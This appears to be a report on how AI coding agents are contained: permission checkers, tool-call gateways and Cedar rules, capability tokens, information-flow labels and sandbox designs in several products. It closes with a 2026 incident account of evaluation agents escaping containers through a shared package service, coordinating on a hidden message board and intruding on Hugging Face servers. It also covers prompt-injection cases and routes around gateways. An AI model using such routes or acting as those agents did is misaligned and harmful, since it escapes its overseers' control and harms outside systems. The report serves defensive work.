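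A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains more of the failures by testing three products on the same tasks. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only her own, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's.

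The checkers had not been told the permitted scope, which partly excuses their misses, though they could have asked. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the scope, the miss rates for those 132 actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents received the scope and repeated the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

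Stronger models did not produce a similar improvement. One seemed to in Claude Code, but it had refused all 197 second-stage requests, which Claude Code treats as blocks. Extra context helped only once the scope was clear. When several models were given the same test, misses fell from 58% to 9% with a scope statement, and to 2% when the checker could also read tool results. This supports OpenAI's decision to let its reviewer read tool results, but the experiment did not measure how many more prompt injections might succeed because of that access.

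### When to ask a person

Unlike a sandbox, an approval step can take purpose and context into account. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, but Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A sandbox that let the agent manage cloud accounts would have permitted either role. A human approver may also know things that aren't in the session, such as which branch a colleague still needs.

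How well a person judges approval requests depends on their attention and expertise, while a file restriction applies the same way to every request. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork partly because it could not expect office workers to evaluate shell commands.

This is a reason to ask people less often, and only about actions that are irreversible, affect something valuable or aren't covered by the rules. Despite its test results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice is reasonable, because someone making one important decision is better placed to judge it than a tester facing the fiftieth prompt of a session. Developers want questions at similar points. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause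 when instructions were ambiguous.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may be approving only out of fatigue.

Gateways can enforce fixed rules without asking anyone, but people seem reluctant to commit to such rules. When Yan let one group of participants set their own rules in advance, they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

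For the login repair, the developer could tell the agent to change only the login code and its tests, and to leave the database alone. Under the filtered network policy, the agent could edit, test and download packages without asking for approval. If it asked to connect to the live customer database to reproduce the failure, she should decide herself, after checking what it would run there and whether a test copy would do.

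## Gateways and permission rules for tool calls

The developer's company could give the agent limited access to the live customer database by withholding the password and offering a few narrow tools instead, such as one that looks up customer accounts and one that deletes them. A gateway, a service between the agent and those tools, checks each call against written rules before passing it on. The part that applies the rules is called the policy engine, and the procedure is generally called pre-action authorization.

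### One call from request to record

Suppose the agent is checking which accounts the login failure has locked. The model produces a request that names the look-up tool and gives its arguments, here a filter for locked accounts and a limit of 10 rows. The harness sends this request to the gateway instead of straight to the database.

The gateway first has to establish which agent is calling and for whom. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If agents share a key, the gateway cannot distinguish the login-repair agent from one that writes marketing emails. The gateway also needs to know the agent's task, because the developer might run another agent to clean up old accounts. If an agent hands work to a second agent, the handover should narrow the permissions, but there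 is no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several handovers.

The policy engine then looks for a matching rule. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, published a specification for this step in March, the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed credential, its passport, that lists its capabilities and limits. For every call, the engine works through the same checks:

1. It refuses the call if the passport is not active.
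2. It refuses if the passport does not list the capability that the tool needs.
3. It looks up the rules for that capability and refuses if there are none.
4. It refuses if the agent's verification level, which ranges from self-declared details to verified financial data, is too low for those rules.
5. It compares the arguments with each rule and refuses if any rule forbids them.
6. It escalates the call if the passport requires approval, and otherwise allows it.

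No model is involved, so the same call under the same passport and rules always gets the same decision. If the authorization service is down, calls are refused by default. The specification includes an escalation step that Uchibeke's software does not yet implement. Another option is to change the call or its result. Rashidi describes a proposal for access control that can redact or summarise data. Here, that might mean returning the locked accounts without the customers' email addresses.

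If the gateway refuses the call, the agent receives the reason as an ordinary tool result and can try something else. If the gateway allows the call, it forwards the request to the database tool and records the agent, the arguments, the decision and the time. The Open Agent Passport signs each record. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) points out that an allowed action can still fail and that a timeout can leave its outcome unknown, so the gateway should log the result separately.

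### A Cedar rule in plain words

AWS lets customers write the rules for its agent gateway in Cedar, an open-source policy language. A rule specifies who may do what, through which gateway and under what conditions. In AWS's format, with the gateway's address shortened, a rule for the look-up tool could be:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"CustomerDB___read_accounts",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"company-gateway"
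)
when { context.input.rows <= 10 };
```

This rule permits any caller to read customer accounts through the company's gateway if the call requests at most 10 rows. To limit the rule to one user, the company would add a condition on the name in the caller's sign-in token.

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. A "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, so if the company forbids account deletion, a "permit" rule added later by mistake cannot re-enable it. Each rule works independently of the others, which makes a set of rules easier to analyse mathematically.

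Cedar can't check whether a rule matches what its author meant. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement for a refund tool is "$500 or less", but the rule beneath it permits only amounts under $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. That mistake is harmless, but a rule that permitted more than its author intended would not be. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 surveyed papers depends on the policy author getting the rules right, and that none addresses authoring errors. AWS can also translate plain English into Cedar, and it tells users to check the result.

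An agent could also get around the 10-row limit by making 400 calls and collecting 4,000 accounts. Uchibeke acknowledges that many small money transfers pose the same problem. AWS offers "temporal" rules that take earlier calls into account. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that the customer's software has to create a session number and send it with every call. The agent should not control that number, because it might pick a new one and start again with a clean history.

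### Roles, capabilities and the origin of data

Role-based permissions depend on who is calling. A company might let developers read accounts but let only administrators delete them. Such rules are easy to write and review, but an agent working for a developer can do anything that developers can do, whatever the task. In one study that Rashidi describes, Claude Code took unrequested actions in none of its runs when the prompt stated the authorised scope, and in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not. Its permissions covered all of those actions, so a role-based rule would have allowed them.

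A capability is a token that lets its holder do a particular thing to a particular resource, and an operator can limit it to one task or part of one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a system called PORTICO that does this for coding agents. In its main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another:

- A contract written before the run gives the agent the first file and its tests, makes the other file available on request, and rules out some packaging notes entirely.
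- When the agent asks for the other file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues tokens for reading and editing it.
- When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels those tokens. The agent still remembers the file's name, but the name alone gives no access.

Only tests that PORTICO itself started count as passing. If the agent merely writes that it has finished, nothing changes.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that never cancelled its tokens. Both completed the tasks equally well, but PORTICO refused all 10 attempts to reuse an old token, while the other version allowed all 10. This small test, run by the system's own author, shows that cancellation works but doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions. PORTICO also needs someone to write a contract for each task. A contract that is too narrow blocks legitimate work, and one that is too broad allows actions that should be blocked.

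A third approach, information-flow control, bases the decision on where data came from. It attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent uses it. One label records whether the source is trusted, and anything derived even partly from an untrusted source counts as untrusted. Another label lists who may read the data. In an example from *Flowsh* (2026), if A, B and C may read one item and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read something derived from both. The policy engine allows a call only if no untrusted data influences a consequential action and every recipient of outgoing data is allowed to read it.

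In the login repair, the agent reads the missing library's documentation, which strangers wrote. If the agent then tried to delete accounts, the engine would block it, even if the developer's role permitted deletion. The engine would also block the agent from putting a customer's record in a public bug report.

Coding agents read untrusted text almost constantly, so nearly everything they produce may soon carry the untrusted label. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this over-tainting. The systems CaMeL and FIDES reduce it by storing untrusted results in variables. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this keeps the untrusted text out of the planning model's context. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. This works well for tasks whose steps don't depend on the hidden text, such as forwarding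 a document, but less well for debugging, where the agent has to read an error message to know what to do next.

*SPIDES* (2026), a system for browser agents, asks the user when a call breaks the rules. For tools that only send data, a call needs to satisfy just one of the two rules. An attacker can't have chosen the recipient if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send.

### What the tests of these designs measured

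Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the Open Agent Passport, tested the Passport in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers, in 1,151 sessions with 4,437 authorization decisions. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under permissive rules and in none of 879 under the strictest rules.

The strictest passport listed no capabilities and had a limit of $0, so the engine could not have approved any transfer, even a legitimate one. The contest is good evidence that persuading the model does not change the policy engine's decisions, but it doesn't show whether the engine can do the harder job of refusing thefts while allowing ordinary payments. Participants also chose which level to attack, so the two groups may have differed. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding network time.

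*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) tests more ordinary rules. The tool runs on the developer's own machine, where it intercepts tool calls and allows them, denies them or asks the user. Aravind, who built it, used a script to run only 14 test cases, including attempts to read private keys, a command to delete a database table and some harmless file reads. AgentWall made the expected decision in 13 cases and took 0.198 milliseconds on average. In the remaining case, it should have asked the user about a command to delete a temporary folder, but it denied the command because a rule against wiping the whole disk also matched that folder's path.

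That error was on the safe side, but rules that match the text of commands can also miss dangerous ones. Rashidi describes a study, ShellSieve, that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile. None of AgentWall's 14 cases included an attempt to get around its rules.

Apps from different companies often share one model's context, which can let one app interfere with another. In a case study from *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), a ride-hailing app's description instructs the model to add $10 to a competitor's fares. IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, memory and model instance. Apps can exchange messages only through a central hub, in fixed formats and with the user's permission. With this separation, the dishonest app could not change the competitor's fares.

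The same team ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and against a version it had built without isolation. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always included a warning. Those attacks would succeed if the user clicked "allow", but the experiment did not include users. The evidence on approval prompts suggests that some users would click it, although a specific warning may help.

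Isolation added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of the test queries. The delay grew with the number of apps. Queries that needed 10 to 13 apps took 127 seconds on average, even with permission granted automatically, compared with 58 seconds without isolation. In a sample of the queries, isolation also raised the cost by 85%. A later paper, *ACE* (2025), objects that earlier defences of this kind trust either the apps' descriptions of themselves or the model's choice of apps. IsolateGPT's hub relies on someone having vetted the descriptions.

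### What a gateway and a sandbox each miss

A gateway can check actions by their meaning, but only when the calls go through it. A sandbox covers everything its processes do, but its rules refer to file paths and network addresses, which reveal little about an action's purpose. Two harmful actions in the login repair show the difference.

| | Gateway | Sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it checks | The name and arguments of each tool call | The files, connections and system calls of every process inside |
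| What its rules can use | The caller, the task, the number of accounts, the amount of money | The path, the destination, the type of system call |
| The agent asks the account tool to delete all locked accounts | Refuses, because the rules permit only look-ups | Allows it, because the company's gateway is a permitted destination |
| The agent installs a permitted package whose set-up script reads a password file and contacts an unknown server | Allows it, because installing the package is a permitted call | Blocks the file access and the connection |

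The agent might delete the locked accounts with good intentions, so that the login tests stop finding them. The sandbox can't distinguish this deletion from any other message to the gateway. When the agent installs the malicious package, the gateway receives only the one-line installation command. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of checks that inspect a tool's arguments, because a process that the tool starts can still do more than the check allowed for.

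Uchibeke also regards the two controls as complementary, but lists sandboxes as no defence against prompt injection. That is too harsh, because even when an agent believes a malicious instruction, a sandbox can stop the agent from carrying it out, as one could have done in Anthropic's pasted-prompt exercise.

### Paths around the gateway

Complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system must check every access, is harder to enforce at a gateway than in a kernel. A program needs a system call to open a file, but an agent with a shell can often reach a service without using the official tool. If the project folder contains the database password and the network is open, the agent can connect to the database directly and bypass the gateway's 10-row limit.

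AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that its engine evaluates every action that goes through the gateway, outside the agent's own code. The gateway uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which lets a server offer both tools that agents call and resources that they read. However, the gateway's rules cover only tools, and requests for resources always pass. If a company published its customer list as a resource, the agent could read all of it.

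How well a check protects also depends on where it runs and whether actions can bypass it. The Open Agent Passport relies on the harness to call the policy engine before every tool call, so anyone who controls the harness can skip the check. Zou and colleagues note that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its policy engine in the same process as the agents, and that its documentation describes this as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Aravind warns that AgentWall protects less if actions can bypass it.

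A sandbox can close most of these paths. If the agent's processes can connect only to the gateway and the package registries, and the sandbox contains no database password, the gateway is the only way to reach the customer accounts. The gateway should run outside the sandbox, where an agent with root access can't edit its rules.

### When the facts change after the check

A correct decision can become wrong before the action takes effect. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose the developer approves deleting all accounts marked as tests when there are 12 of them. While the request waits in a queue, a colleague's script wrongly marks 300 real customer accounts as tests. The agent's identity, the tool and the approval are all still valid, but the deletion now removes 312 accounts.

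Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks in which an agent uses email, banking and similar tools, and found a possible gap of this kind in 56. They tested their own defences, which included rewriting the user's request, detecting risky sequences of calls and combining two calls into one operation. Together, these reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. The detector caught only 14% of the risky sequences that the agent actually planned. Combining calls shortened the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, but a busy database can still change many times in 0.08 seconds.

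A gateway that handles several calls at once can let agents exceed their budget. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), agents have spent 9 of their 10 credits when two one-credit calls arrive together. The gateway checks both against the same total and allows both, so spending reaches 11. The risk is greater when a call needs a person's approval, because other calls can use up the budget while it is pending.

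*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reproduces a similar failure with live models. One session asked to change a file and waited for approval. Another session then saved a newer version. When the first session's approval came through, the system rechecked the identity, the path and the permission, but not whether the file was still the version the approval covered, so it overwrote the newer work.

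The remedy is to check again at the moment of the change, and to make the check and the change a single step that nothing can interrupt. Checking separately that the approval is valid and that the version number is current can still let an unapproved change through. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives the example of a support ticket with one approval for version 7 and another for version 8. Someone then revokes the approval for version 8. A request that combines the version 7 approval with the version 8 number passes both checks, because that approval is still valid and version 8 is still current, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

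The approval for the account deletion should therefore list the 12 accounts and their versions, and the database should delete them only if they still match. A gateway alone can't guarantee this when the data belongs to another service. In a trial with GitHub, *Matoi* (2026) checked permission immediately before sending each request but could not recall a request already sent. If the developer changed her mind just after the gateway forwarded the deletion, only the database could still stop it.

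## How deployed agent systems combine these controls

Deployed agent systems combine several of these controls, and what each control protects depends on where the system's parts run. The location of the harness, which often holds the key or login for the model, varies most. If the harness runs in the same sandbox as the agent's code, one boundary contains both, but code that becomes root there can read the harness's secrets and change its records. If the harness runs outside, the sandbox protects it from that code, but the harness becomes part of the trusted computing base because a bug in how it handles output from the sandbox could let an attacker reach the host.

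It helps to compare whole systems by where the harness runs, where the agent's code runs, what passes between them, who can grant an exception, and what the user has to understand.

### Anthropic's three products

When someone asks claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for a chart or a calculation, Claude may write and run code to produce it. The code runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container whose files last only for that session. It cannot reach the user's disk, so users don't have to judge whether commands are safe. Anthropic was mainly protecting its own systems, and its customers from one another, so before launch its engineers concentrated on network settings, logins between internal services and the software that starts the containers.

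This arrangement limits what Claude can do. The developer with the failing login tests would have to upload her project and copy the repair back by hand. The container also doesn't restrict connectors, which link Claude to services such as GitHub. Anthropic warns that a connector that passes its malware checks can still load a file with hidden instructions into the model's context.

Claude Code's harness runs on the user's own computer with the user's permissions, and can start each command in a process sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) found that this sandbox was optional in a copy of the source code from March 2026. The user can grant exceptions, and has to understand shell commands well enough to know when to refuse. Anthropic considers this reasonable for developers because they can read such commands and already install packages from untrusted sources several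 times a week. The argument about packages is weak, because installing them shows only that developers tolerate the risk, not that they can assess it. For unsupervised runs, Anthropic supplies a ready-made container configuration, so nobody has to approve each action.

Cowork, the product for office workers, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that uses the hypervisor built into macOS or Windows. Company administrators can restrict which folders users share with the virtual machine.

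### Why Anthropic moved Cowork's harness

In the first version of Cowork, the harness also ran inside the virtual machine, as an ordinary Linux user. No program outside the virtual machine had the authority to run a command without the sandbox, so no exception could be made even if a hidden instruction persuaded the agent or a tired user approved the request. This was a stronger guarantee than Claude Code offers, but Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, because the harness couldn't start either.

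Anthropic moved the harness to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine crashes, Claude can now still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still applies the file and network limits to any code the agent runs.

That is right about the code, but moving the harness to the host changed what users have to trust. The harness now handles text from the model and the virtual machine while running on the host, so a flaw in it is more dangerous than before. Anthropic does not describe any way for the new harness to run a command outside the virtual machine, but preventing this now depends on the harness being correct, whereas the old design's structure ruled it out.

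Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These programs run on the user's computer and give an agent access to other resources there, such as a database. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and could break when it updated. Some could not work there because they had to communicate with other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

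Moving the tool servers probably matters more to security than moving the harness. If an office worker connects Cowork to a customer database through a local server, the agent can use any function that server offers, and the virtual machine does not restrict it. This risk is only partly new, because servers that needed other programs on the host always had to run there.

### Inspect sends commands in from outside

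AISI designed Inspect from the start to run the harness and the tools' code outside the sandbox and send commands in. AISI believes this improves security because Inspect explicitly allows and starts everything that happens inside. Inspect does control each command this way, but a command can set off other actions that Inspect neither allowed nor started, as the package with a malicious set-up script showed.

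The arrangement also makes sandboxes interchangeable. AISI lists Docker as a built-in option and six more options available through add-on packages, including virtual machines and commercial cloud sandboxes. An evaluator can move a dangerous test from a container to a virtual machine without redesigning the agent. Inspect creates a separate sandbox for each test item, so one attempt cannot affect another. AISI has helped the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research adopt some of the same sandboxes.

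Inspect sends commands into the sandbox and receives files and command output back. AISI has warned that a future agent might use this returned data to attack Inspect's own Python code. By default, Inspect limits file reads to 100 MB and command output to 10 MB, mainly to stop a runaway program from exhausting memory. With the built-in sandboxes, it drops the beginning of any command output over the limit without reporting an error. A scoring program that parses the remainder could then give a wrong result.

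A tool can also have more rights in the sandbox than the agent using it. Inspect's functions for reading and writing files use the sandbox's default account unless the tool's author names another. If the default account is root, an agent whose shell runs under a restricted account might use a file-reading tool to open files that the shell can't, such as the test's answers. AISI tells tool authors to run these functions under the same account as the agent's other tools.

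When no one supplies a container configuration, Inspect generates one that disables the network. A custom configuration replaces this entire default, including the network setting, and Docker allows internet connections by default. An evaluator who writes a custom file just to raise a memory limit could therefore accidentally give the agent internet access by leaving out the line that disables the network.

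Inspect's users have to understand container networks and install security updates themselves, because Inspect checks only that Docker is new enough to have the features it needs. They can also select the "local" option, which has no sandbox.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) describes how OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, runs a small server inside the container. The server receives requests over the network from a controller on the host, which gives the two parts a clear interface. However, an agent that became root in the container could alter the server, so the controller should not trust the server's replies.

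### OpenAI's Codex and Sandbox Agents

Like Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex runs both its harness and its commands on the user's computer. Its sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex uses the sandbox built into macOS, a native one on Windows, and Bubblewrap on Linux. If Bubblewrap is missing, Codex tries a bundled substitute, which needs a kernel feature that some Linux distributions restrict. Codex warns the user at startup if it can't use that feature.

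Users make two separate choices. The sandbox mode sets what commands can reach:

- **Read-only:** Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- **Workspace-write:** Codex can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands. This is the default for local work.
- **Full access:** the sandbox is off.

The other choice is the approval policy. Codex can ask for approval before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to cross the sandbox's boundary, or never. For her login repair, the developer could choose workspace-write and "never", and Codex would work uninterrupted inside the sandbox. With full access and "never", she would have neither the sandbox nor the approval prompts to protect her. The two combinations are easy to confuse because both run without prompts.

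The developer can make narrow exceptions, such as adding one more writable folder or writing a rule that lets commands that begin a certain way run outside the sandbox. The model can also request more access. Rombaut found a tool for this in Codex, along with a second model that scored the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocked calls that scored above 80.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that combine rules for files and network destinations. Administrators can restrict which profiles employees may use. OpenAI permits its own staff to use only the read-only and workspace-write modes. It also requires web search to fetch pages from OpenAI's cache rather than from live sites, so that the search tool, which runs outside the sandbox, cannot contact an attacker's server directly.

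Codex also has a cloud version, in which the agent's code runs in isolated environments that OpenAI manages. As with claude.ai, a faulty command there cannot damage the user's laptop.

OpenAI's Sandbox Agents are for developers who build their own agents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes an isolated environment with its own files, shell, installed packages and snapshots. The environment comes with OpenAI's software development kits for Python and TypeScript. The harness is part of the developer's application, and the developer decides which data to mount and which network ports to expose. The application's users may not know it has a sandbox, so its safety depends on the developer's choices.

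### Gemini CLI and OpenCode

Google's Gemini CLI is a coding agent that runs in a terminal. In the spring, Rombaut classified it as having no isolation, but Barbaste and colleagues found native sandboxes for three operating systems in the July version. Google may have added the sandboxes between the two studies, or the studies may have treated an optional sandbox differently. Gemini CLI also has configurable rules that allow a tool call, block it or ask the user.

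Google ended service for that version on its consumer plans on June 18, 2026, but kept it for companies with certain licences. Google hasn't published the source code of its successor, Antigravity CLI, so outside researchers can't check the sandbox by reading the code.

OpenCode, which had more GitHub stars than any other dedicated coding agent in July, has no operating-system sandbox. A server does the work, and separate programs provide the terminal, web browser and code editor interfaces. OpenCode analyses each command's syntax and applies permission rules before running it, and it may ask the user for approval. This analysis should catch some dangerous commands that simple text matching misses. But once a developer approves installing a missing package, nothing in OpenCode stops the package's set-up script from reading her cloud credentials.

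OpenCode also shows why a written description is poor evidence of a control. The instructions for its editing tool tell the model that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read.

| System | Where the harness runs | Where the agent's code runs | What crosses the boundary | Who can grant an exception | What the user must understand |
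| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | A container on those servers | Uploaded files, results | Anthropic; users can add connectors | What each connector can do |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | User's computer | A process sandbox there | Commands, output, project files | The user | Shell commands |
| Cowork | User's computer | A virtual machine there | Commands, output, shared folders, filtered traffic | Administrators; users choose folders and tools | What the folders contain and what each tool can do |
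| Inspect | Evaluator's machine | A container or virtual machine | Commands, output, test files | The author of the test | Container and network settings |
| Codex on a laptop | User's computer | A process sandbox there | Commands, output, workspace files | The user or a second model, within an employer's limits | The chosen mode, and any command that leaves the sandbox |
| Sandbox Agents | The developer's application | An isolated environment | Commands, mounted data, open ports | The developer | Little, if the developer chose well |
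| Gemini CLI, July version | User's computer | A process sandbox there, when in use | Commands, output, project files | The user, through rules and prompts | The rules, and any command it asks about |
| OpenCode | User's computer | The same computer, with no sandbox | No boundary | The user | Every command it asks about |

Companies can also add a sandbox above the harness. Omnigent, which the software company Databricks released in June 2026, runs Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and other agents through one interface and puts the same kind of sandbox around each. This could give OpenCode users a sandbox, which OpenCode itself lacks.

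### What surveys of agent software found

These products are not a representative sample, and several researchers have studied a wider range of systems. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of 11 agent systems, mostly in versions from July 2026. Four had no sandbox: OpenCode, Aider, Pi and OpenClaw. A fifth, Mistral Vibe, offered only a separate working copy of the project, which makes mistakes easier to undo but doesn't restrict what a command can access.

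Rombaut examined 13 open-source coding agents, chosen from 22 candidates. Five used Docker containers, and only one, Codex, used the operating system's own sandbox. Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode had no isolation. The other four used methods such as saving a copy of the files after each step or keeping edits in memory. The agents with containers were mostly built for benchmarks, where the project is a disposable copy. Developers use interactive agents on real projects with their own tools, and Rombaut found no common approach to protecting those projects.

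*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares five coding agents and rates Codex's security model the most comprehensive, citing its sandboxes for macOS, Linux and Windows. This rating reflects how many operating systems the protection covers, not how well it withstands an attack.

The largest survey covers 70 agent projects as they stood on March 23, 2026. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, found the following kinds of isolation:

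| Isolation | Share of the 70 projects |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17% |
| Separate processes with basic limits | 45% |
| Containers | 31% |
| WebAssembly | 7% |

Hu also reports that every project with container isolation had a policy engine, compared with 23% of the others. In the sample of 70, that means about 22 projects had both, and about 11 of the other 48 had only a policy engine. Other figures in the paper are inconsistent with these. Hu gives the share of projects with both features as 0.89, or about 62 projects, which is impossible if only about 22 had containers. Hu also states that the two features occurred together 3.4 times as often as chance would predict, but the percentages give about 2.1.

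Even if the percentages are right, using containers may not cause projects to adopt policy engines. A team that sells to large companies might add both because its customers ask for them. Hu makes no causal claim, and finds that projects with powerful tools do not necessarily have good safeguards. Hu also finds that 40% of projects kept no record of security events.

AI agents helped with the reading for Hu's survey, and researchers checked the agents' findings against the sources. A second check of 15 projects produced 94% agreement before discussion. But the evidence was uneven. Hu classified Codex from public descriptions, although its source code is available and Rombaut read it, as did Barbaste and colleagues.

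Ansari compared what AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer developers who build agents on their platforms. Ansari considers OpenAI's Sandbox Agents the only sandbox supplied by a vendor, and says the other vendors leave customers to build or configure their own. Anthropic, for example, defines its shell and computer-use tools and provides an example container, but the customer has to run the sandbox. Ansari's claim that customers must supply their own sandbox is doubtful for Google, because Ansari's own evidence includes usage limits for Google's code-execution sandboxes. The comparison relies on vendors' documentation. Sandboxing was one of 20 governance measures that Ansari rated. A second person checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

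Reading code or documentation can show that a control exists, but not how many users leave it on, whether their settings are sensible or whether it would stop an attack. The surveys also count each project once, so a hobby project with a handful of users has the same weight as Codex. Several well-known agents appear in more than one survey, which makes the agreement between surveys weaker evidence than it seems.

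### Stronger isolation for users who can't judge commands

Anthropic concludes from its products that administrators should set an absolute, always-on boundary when approving an exception takes expertise that typical users lack. Isolation should therefore be stronger where users are less able to judge what an agent is doing. Claude Code and Cowork follow this pattern. Claude.ai also has strong isolation, but it would need it even if all its users were experts, because strangers share the servers.

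OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app, which is meant for a broad audience, has the same permission modes as Codex, according to the company's Chinese-language documentation, *权限* ("Permissions"). By default, the app works in the current workspace and asks the user before going beyond it. Automatic review and full access appear in the menu only after the user turns them on in the settings, and an organisation can block them. An office worker might therefore still have to decide whether to let a command run outside the sandbox, a decision Anthropic thinks such users shouldn't face.

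OpenClaw departs further from the principle. It is a personal assistant that people reach through WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services, so many of its users may never have used a terminal. Barbaste and colleagues found no sandbox in it.

Inspect isolates agents strongly even though its users are experts, for whom the principle alone would suggest weaker isolation. Its sandboxes have to be strong because evaluators may be testing a model that is trying to escape. The level of isolation should therefore depend on the agent's abilities and the value of what it could reach, as well as the users' expertise.

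Expertise also helps only if people use it. The employee who ran the pasted prompt in the February exercise worked at Anthropic, but still started an agent that sent out cloud credentials. The principle also assumes there is an administrator, but someone who uses Cowork at home has to decide alone which local tool servers to trust.

The principle is still a good reason to protect beginners, but experts shouldn't take reassurance from it. The developer can judge a shell command while she watches her agent repair the login code. If she lets the agent run overnight, nobody is checking its commands, and she needs the kind of boundary that Anthropic built for office workers.

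## How containment failed in the incidents of 2026

The agents in the best-documented containment failures of 2026 also worked for hours or days with nobody checking their commands. Most had hacking tasks rather than code to repair, and the organisations testing them had switched off some usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In each case, some agents acted against real systems outside their task, but a different control failed each time.

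| Where | What the operator relied on | What gave way | What held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, May to July | Isolated containers with access to an internal package service | The package service, which could reach the internet | Network rules against direct internet connections |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular, from January | A network that both companies believed was closed | Nothing had to, because the connection was open | The separation from Anthropic's own internal systems |
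| AISI, July | Virtual machines, with internet access allowed on purpose | The assumption that agents would keep to their task | The virtual machines |

### A package service that every sandbox could reach

OpenAI ran each agent's code in its own container, in many cases with no internet access. Agents often needed to install software, so the containers could reach Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that could download from the internet. According to OpenAI, many of these workloads used the same login for the service. The agents were therefore isolated from each other only as long as they used the service only for packages.

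The failures began with tasks that the sandbox made impossible. On May 8, in a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not reach. It tried to get the package service to fetch outside material, which failed but left a file in the service. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board. They could do this without a security flaw because the shared login let each agent write where the others could read.

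By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service, partly by using information on the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. The leaders who handled the service's failure in July did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of these early signals.

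Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. In OpenAI's own timeline, these events are a month apart. The internal team made its observation in late May, and staff let the run continue after a network alert on June 27, the day after agents had gained administrator rights over the package service. The longer gap is arguably worse, since OpenAI had two chances to connect the signs.

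Heavy use by the agents brought the service down on July 4. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, which also cleared the board, and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. The main intrusion followed:

- **July 8:** Agents regained internet access through the package service and built a new message board.
- **July 10:** An agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed in public, and shared them on the board.
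- **July 11 to 13:** Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **July 19:** A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the package service's credentials. On the same day, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.
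- **July 20 and 21:** OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face, and then disclosed its involvement publicly.

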